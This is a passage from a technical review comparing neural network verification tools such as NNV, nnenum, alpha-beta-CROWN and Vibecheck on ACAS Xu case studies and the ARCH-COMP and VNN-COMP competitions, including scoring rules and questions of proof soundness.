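- **Splitting.** NNV has to cut the starting box into pieces in advance and follow each piece separately. nnenum splits during the analysis. It first uses a quick over-approximation to check whether a set allows more than one advisory, and only then uses exact analysis to divide the set into parts with one advisory each.
- **The plant.** NNV uses CORA to enclose a model with nine nonlinear equations. nnenum simulates the aircraft's motion and fits a linear approximation to it within each set.

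nnenum's linear approximation is accurate when the sets are small, and its results look very similar to simulations. But the study gives no bound on the approximation error, so nnenum owes part of its speed to a weaker guarantee. NNV can also compute the positions between decisions, whereas the comparison with nnenum covers only the moments at which the network decides.

The 39 hours were already an improvement for NNV. In the 2021 conference version, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues gave NNV a starting box with one hundredth of the area and skipped the early part of each flight. When the intruder approached from directly behind, NNV ran out of memory until they removed the uncertainty in one direction.

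The two tools did not analyse exactly the same system. In the head-on encounter and the one with the intruder directly behind, the advisories differed between the tools at one step. Across 1,000 random simulations of the encounter with the intruder behind, the aircraft's sideways position differed by 243 feet on average and by at most about 1,100 feet. Different equation solvers or small differences between the models may be the cause. The aircraft stayed much further than 500 feet from the intruder in all ten encounters, so the discrepancy does not change the verdict, but it could in a closer encounter.

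Ten safe encounters are also weak evidence that the rest of the airspace is safe. Bak and Tran's 2022 paper on closed-loop ACAS Xu, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, uses backreachability, which works backwards from unsafe states and so does not depend on a choice of starting positions. Its finding that the compressed system is unsafe is compatible with the earlier result, because the earlier study did not claim to cover every encounter.

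### nnenum inside Verse

In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues at the University of Illinois used nnenum as part of a larger closed-loop tool. They combined it with Verse, a Python library for analysing scenarios with several moving vehicles. In each cycle, nnenum determines which advisories are possible for the current set of states. For each advisory, Verse then computes a reach tube, the region the aircraft could pass through before the next decision. The group also added random noise to the sensor that measures the intruder's position.

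Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested two scenarios with a decision every second, starting the aircraft anywhere along a line 2,000 feet long. In the first, the aircraft flew at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579. No reach tube crossed the intruder's path within 96 seconds, and they judged the scenario safe. In the second, the aircraft flew at 690 feet per second and the intruder at 1,147, and about half of the reach tubes crossed the intruder's path within 100 seconds.

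The second result is a warning rather than a proven collision, since the two aircraft would have to reach the crossing point at the same time. The first also falls short of a proof, because Verse uses simulations to estimate how far nearby trajectories can drift apart, and its estimate holds only with a certain probability. The guarantee for the whole loop is therefore statistical, even where nnenum's analysis of the network is exact.

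### NNV in ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. In 2019, the category's first year, three tools verified fewer than two of the five benchmarks on average. By 2022 there were ten benchmarks and four tools, the returning NNV and JuliaReach and the newcomers CORA and POLAR (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). The tools solved 60 percent of instances in 2021, 75 percent in 2022 and 78 percent in 2023.

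Manzanas Lopez (2023) gives the following times in seconds for the 2023 competition, in which all three tools ran on the same server. A dash means the tool reached no verdict. The correct verdict for both pendulum benchmarks and the airplane was a violation.

| Benchmark | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.7 | 0.5 | 25 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 25 | 1,491 | 22 |
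| TORA, ReLU-tanh controller | 15 | 1.5 | 2,149 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 12 | 5.2 | 4,074 |
| Unicycle | 13 | 61 | – |
| VerticalCAS (average) | 0.1 | 1.0 (2 of 8 cases) | 3.2 |
| Single pendulum | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 3.1 | 1.1 | 45 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 6.2 | 5.3 | 43 |
| Airplane | 11 | 4.8 | 42 |
| Attitude control | 8.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Quadrotor | 358 | – | – |
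| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – |

NNV solved six of the ten benchmarks, JuliaReach eight and CORA nine. NNV was the fastest tool on one row, the ReLU controller for TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, and the slowest on the other eight rows it solved. Two of its TORA runs, which took 36 and 68 minutes, succeeded for the first time that year. They were slow because NNV had to divide the starting states into many pieces.

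These results only partly support the view that control is NNV's strength. Its main advantage is the range of problems it can handle, including control loops, which tools for networks alone cannot. Its team encoded all ten benchmarks. NNV also settled all eight cases of VerticalCAS, an aircraft system that switches between nine networks, whereas CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for such switching and needed custom algorithms. But among tools designed for control loops, NNV was the least precise and usually the slowest.

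The plant's dynamics alone probably do not explain this, because NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants. CORA's developers use polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets, for both the network and the plant, and refine the approximation of individual neurons where necessary. Manzanas Lopez credits these two techniques for CORA's success on the quadrotor.

NNV took part again in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 competition had five tools and twelve benchmarks, and Manzanas Lopez (2024) lists NNV's times on the two slow TORA controllers among that year's notable speed-ups, which reached a factor of ten. The benchmarks stayed the same in 2025, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) notes slight further speed-ups for NNV on some of them.

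In 2026, the four participants were CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax. In their report, Sasaki and colleagues do not explain why NNV was absent, although the first three of them, including Johnson, are at Vanderbilt. The twelve benchmarks were again unchanged. CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all took about ten seconds or less to verify the unicycle and attitude control benchmarks, which NNV had failed to verify in 2023. CORA's time on the quadrotor fell to 33 seconds, and spacecraft docking remained unsolved.

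## Competition results, 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP compares verification tools on open-loop problems. The first contest, in 2020, did not rank its entrants. The organisers standardised file formats and hardware in 2021 and automated the runs in 2022. They later raised the penalty for wrong answers, and in 2024 they split the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track.

### Rules and referees

Under the current rules, a tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one and gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", with no bonus for speed. Each benchmark's totals are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100, and negative totals count as zero. Since every benchmark has the same weight, an instance in a 12-instance benchmark counts 90 times as much as one in a 1,080-instance benchmark.

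The correct answers to most instances are not known in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that claimed a proof are wrong. A false proof is therefore penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances of a benchmark of vision transformers, while the overall winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof there was unlikely to be detected. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the contest result is weak evidence that they are.

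Bak, Johnson and members of several rival teams help run the contest they enter. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several safeguards. The organisers run every tool automatically on rented machines of equal cost, and teams fix their settings before they see the final test instances. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. The result files and scoring scripts are public, and in 2026 the organisers published the evaluation platform as well.

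Teams can still propose benchmarks that suit their own tools. Bak's group proposed linearizenn, on which nnenum got full marks in both 2025 and 2026. The α,β-CROWN team, which won both years, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026.

### Places and scores

The table covers the regular track in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 contest had two rankings because the organisers scored it under two rules for checking counterexamples. n2v and Vibecheck are new tools from the Vanderbilt and Stony Brook groups.

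| Contest | Tool | Place | Score | Share of maximum | Instances solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 1 of 7 | 1,566.9 | 98% | 2,575 | 0 |
| | NNV | 5 | 796.4 | 50% | 1,101 | 0 |
| | nnenum | 6 | 740.3 | 46% | 1,596 | 0 |
| 2025, small tolerance | α,β-CROWN | 1 of 7 | 1,600.0 | 100% | 2,575 | 0 |
| | nnenum | 5 | 740.8 | 46% | 1,596 | 0 |
| | NNV | 6 | 697.3 | 44% | 1,082 | 19 |
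| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 1 of 13 | 2,344.0 | 98% | 3,164 | 1 |
| | Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 95% | 3,108 | 0 |
| | NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 48% | 1,991 | 0 |
| | n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 41% | 1,677 | 0 |
| | nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 20% | 1,378 | 58 |

In 2025 nnenum and NNV had similar scores, although nnenum solved about 500 more instances. That lead came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses small networks that classify sentences. nnenum solved 976 of its 1,080 instances and NNV solved 348. NNV made up the difference in score by entering 15 of the 16 benchmarks, while nnenum entered 11.

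### Why GPU bound propagation leads

α,β-CROWN comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Instead of a set of states, it computes a linear function that lies above each output and another that lies below it.

In the small network from the earlier sections, adding the upper bounds on the two ReLUs shows that the output z is at most x₁ + 2, and so at most 3. The relaxed star gave the same bound, but bound propagation finds it without solving an LP.

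The Greek letters stand for two refinements. Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, and the tool adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. When it splits a neuron into a negative and a positive case, it adds a multiple β of the new constraint to the bound and adjusts β too. If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits again.

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly, and a GPU can process many parts of a split problem at once. LP solvers are much harder to run on GPUs this way. The star-set methods in nnenum and NNV run only on the CPU. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound.

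nnenum also trails because it supports fewer kinds of network and is often poor at finding counterexamples. On a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers proposed by the CORA team, with 180 instances and about 30 seconds for each, nnenum proved 21 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 25, but nnenum found only one counterexample while α,β-CROWN found 127. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting, also proved 21 instances but found 126 counterexamples, so a better attack would have helped nnenum far more on this benchmark than better proofs.

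### ACAS Xu and control benchmarks in 2025

ACAS Xu is nnenum's strongest benchmark. In 2025, nnenum solved all 186 instances, as did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University. NNV solved 110 and came last of the seven tools. It found 71 of the 139 proofs and 39 of the 47 counterexamples.

Two other benchmarks concern control, but they too check a network without running a full control loop. In linearizenn, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and the tool must prove that the network stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear controller. NNV solved 41 of the 60 instances, while nnenum and every other tool listed solved all of them.

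The second benchmark, cersyve, uses networks that serve as safety certificates for controllers. A valid certificate must mark out a region of safe states that the system never leaves, and the tool must check this over the entire state space. NNV solved 3 of the 12 instances, all by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved all 12. nnenum does not appear in the results.

NNV handles a wider range of closed-loop problems than most VNN-COMP tools, which cannot analyse a plant. But these results provide no evidence that NNV is better at checking the networks used in control.

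### Two rankings for one contest

The 2025 organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another. They therefore published two rankings. In the first, which is the official one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when the organisers reran it in their own environment. The second allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

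The choice mattered most for NNV on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of image classifiers with 17 or 19 convolutional layers. The task is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change its label. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances and no counterexamples. Under the first rule, it received 1,900 points, the highest total, and a score of 100. α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances and found 29 counterexamples, for a score of 67.9.

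The 190 proofs and 29 counterexamples cannot all be right, because they add up to 219 answers for 200 instances. Both tools therefore received points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. The scoring presumably credited borderline counterexamples without counting them against other tools.

Under the second rule, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. NNV earned 1,710 points for the remaining 171 and lost 2,850 for the errors, for a total of −1,140 and a score of zero. Its overall score fell by about 99 points, which put it behind nnenum.

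The second result is probably closer to the truth. The benchmark's designers, in a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, say that about 18 percent of the instances have known adversarial examples and were kept to catch unsound tools. If that share held in 2025, about 36 of the 200 properties were false. NNV claimed to have proved all but ten of the 200, so at least 26 of its proofs would be false.

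### What NNV's probabilistic mode guarantees

NNV's entry combined star sets with a method based on conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a sample to give a guarantee about new cases. In its simplest form, the user draws n random inputs from the allowed set, runs the network on each and records how close each output comes to breaking the property. Another input drawn the same way then has a probability of at least n/(n + 1) of doing no worse than the worst of these.

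Tumlin and colleagues point out that the computation the method needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on its architecture. The method therefore works on networks far too large for exact analysis. But its guarantee covers a random input, not every input as the competition requires.

Suppose the property for the small network is that z stays below 1.99. This is false because z reaches 2 at x = (1, 0), but only about 0.25 percent of the input square violates it. A test of 300 random inputs would miss every violation nearly half the time. One could then correctly report that a new random input satisfies the property with a probability of at least 99.67 percent. For an image with 3,072 input values, the inputs that fool a classifier can make up a far smaller share, and an attack that searches for them will find examples that random sampling would almost never find.

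Kaulen and colleagues do not identify the method behind NNV's CIFAR-100 answers, so it is not established that the probabilistic mode produced them. The circumstantial evidence points that way:

- NNV claimed almost twice as many proofs as α,β-CROWN on networks where star-set methods usually struggle.
- A correctly implemented star-set proof should not fail on 19 instances, whereas a sampling method can easily miss rare violations.
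- NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, a benchmark with a similar network. Its team chose a method for each benchmark separately, which could explain such a large difference.

A bug in the star-set code or in the conversion of the networks could also be the cause. The contest's scoring has no separate category for statistical guarantees, so a tool that reports one as a proof earns the same 10 points as a tool that reports an actual proof.

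### The 2026 rule and nnenum's errors

For 2026 the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed set. If the output also breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its 10 points but no other tool loses points, so two opposite answers can still both earn points.

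Under this rule, NNV had no recorded errors and nnenum had 58. Of these, 54 were on safeNLP, two on malbeware (a malware detection benchmark), one on ACAS Xu and one on cersyve. On safeNLP, the penalties reduced nnenum's score from about 78 to 2.9.

The competition counts missing or invalid counterexamples as errors, along with false proofs, and Ladner and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind. Invalid counterexamples are the more likely explanation for the errors on safeNLP. NeuralSAT went from no errors there in 2025 to 86 in 2026, although the two reports list the same version of its code. nnenum's results also fit this explanation, because its 579 valid counterexamples and 54 errors add up to 633, close to the 636 counterexamples it found in 2025. An invalid counterexample is less serious than a false proof because it results in a false alarm or an undocumented violation,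 not in an unsafe network being reported as safe.

Even without the penalties, nnenum would have scored about 617, behind tenth-placed ACT with 650. It had no results on 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and it solved fewer instances than the year before on several benchmarks used in both years.

| Benchmark | Instances | nnenum 2025 | nnenum 2026 | NNV 2025 | NNV 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
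| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 183 | 110 | 177 | 186 |
| linearizenn | 60 | 60 | 60 | 41 | 60 | 60 |
| cersyve | 12 | – | 3 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 976 | 841 | 348 | 899 | 1,080 |
| malbeware | 150 | 137 | 87 | 53 | 136 | 150 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 44 | 31 | 18 | 50 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | – | – | 1 | 90 | 177 |

The organisers draw new instances for some benchmarks each year, so small changes mean little. The large changes go in opposite directions for the two tools. NNV more than doubled its total on safeNLP and malbeware. On ACAS Xu its total nearly matched nnenum's, and its score was higher, 95.2 to 90.3, because nnenum made one error.

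nnenum still handles many ACAS Xu instances very quickly. It proved most instances of properties 3 and 4 in under half a second, when α,β-CROWN often took about 1.5 seconds. On harder instances the order reverses. Three proofs that took nnenum between 61 and 68 seconds took α,β-CROWN between 2 and 13.

NNV's entry again included the probabilistic mode, so some of the 1,028 proofs it reported in 2026 may be statistical guarantees. None was counted as an error, which is reassuring but means only that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

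### n2v

n2v is Vanderbilt's successor to NNV, rewritten in Python to work directly with PyTorch, the library in which many researchers build their networks. It needs no commercial licence, which removes NNV's dependence on MATLAB. It offers exact and approximate analysis with star sets, zonotopes and boxes, and it solves LPs in batches with HiGHS, a free solver. It also has a gradient-based attack and a probabilistic mode of its own.

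In its first contest, n2v found more counterexamples than NNV (1,045 to 963) but reported far fewer proofs (632 to 1,028). It solved 118 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances but none of the 45 for property 1, which was also the hardest property for nnenum's exact method in 2020. It found all 50 counterexamples on SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas, but proved none of the 50 safe instances.

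n2v did better on one control benchmark in the extended track, a nonlinear version of adaptive cruise control, where it solved 39 of 50 instances and NNV solved 19. Both were behind α,β-CROWN, which solved all 50, and Vibecheck, which solved 49.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Bak described the work in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and letting an AI model write most of the code.

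Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable ReLU slopes like those in α,β-CROWN. A branch-and-bound solver on the GPU handles the splitting. Star sets are only one part of the tool, so its success is not evidence that they can compete with bound propagation on their own.

Vibecheck scored 100 on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks and finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN. More than half of that gap came from the traffic sign recognition benchmark, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN 36. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances. In the extended track it also came second, with 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600, while NNV came fourth with 271.3.

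The contest found no wrong answers in either track from Vibecheck, a verifier written largely by an AI model. This is fairly strong evidence against the soundness bugs one might expect in such a tool, because α,β-CROWN alone found 1,182 counterexamples in the regular track, and any valid one would have exposed a false proof by Vibecheck on the same instance. Vibecheck also solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, whose correct answers the designer knew in advance.

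But nobody can check most of its 1,947 proofs, or most of any other tool's, this way. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term remedy, which is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.
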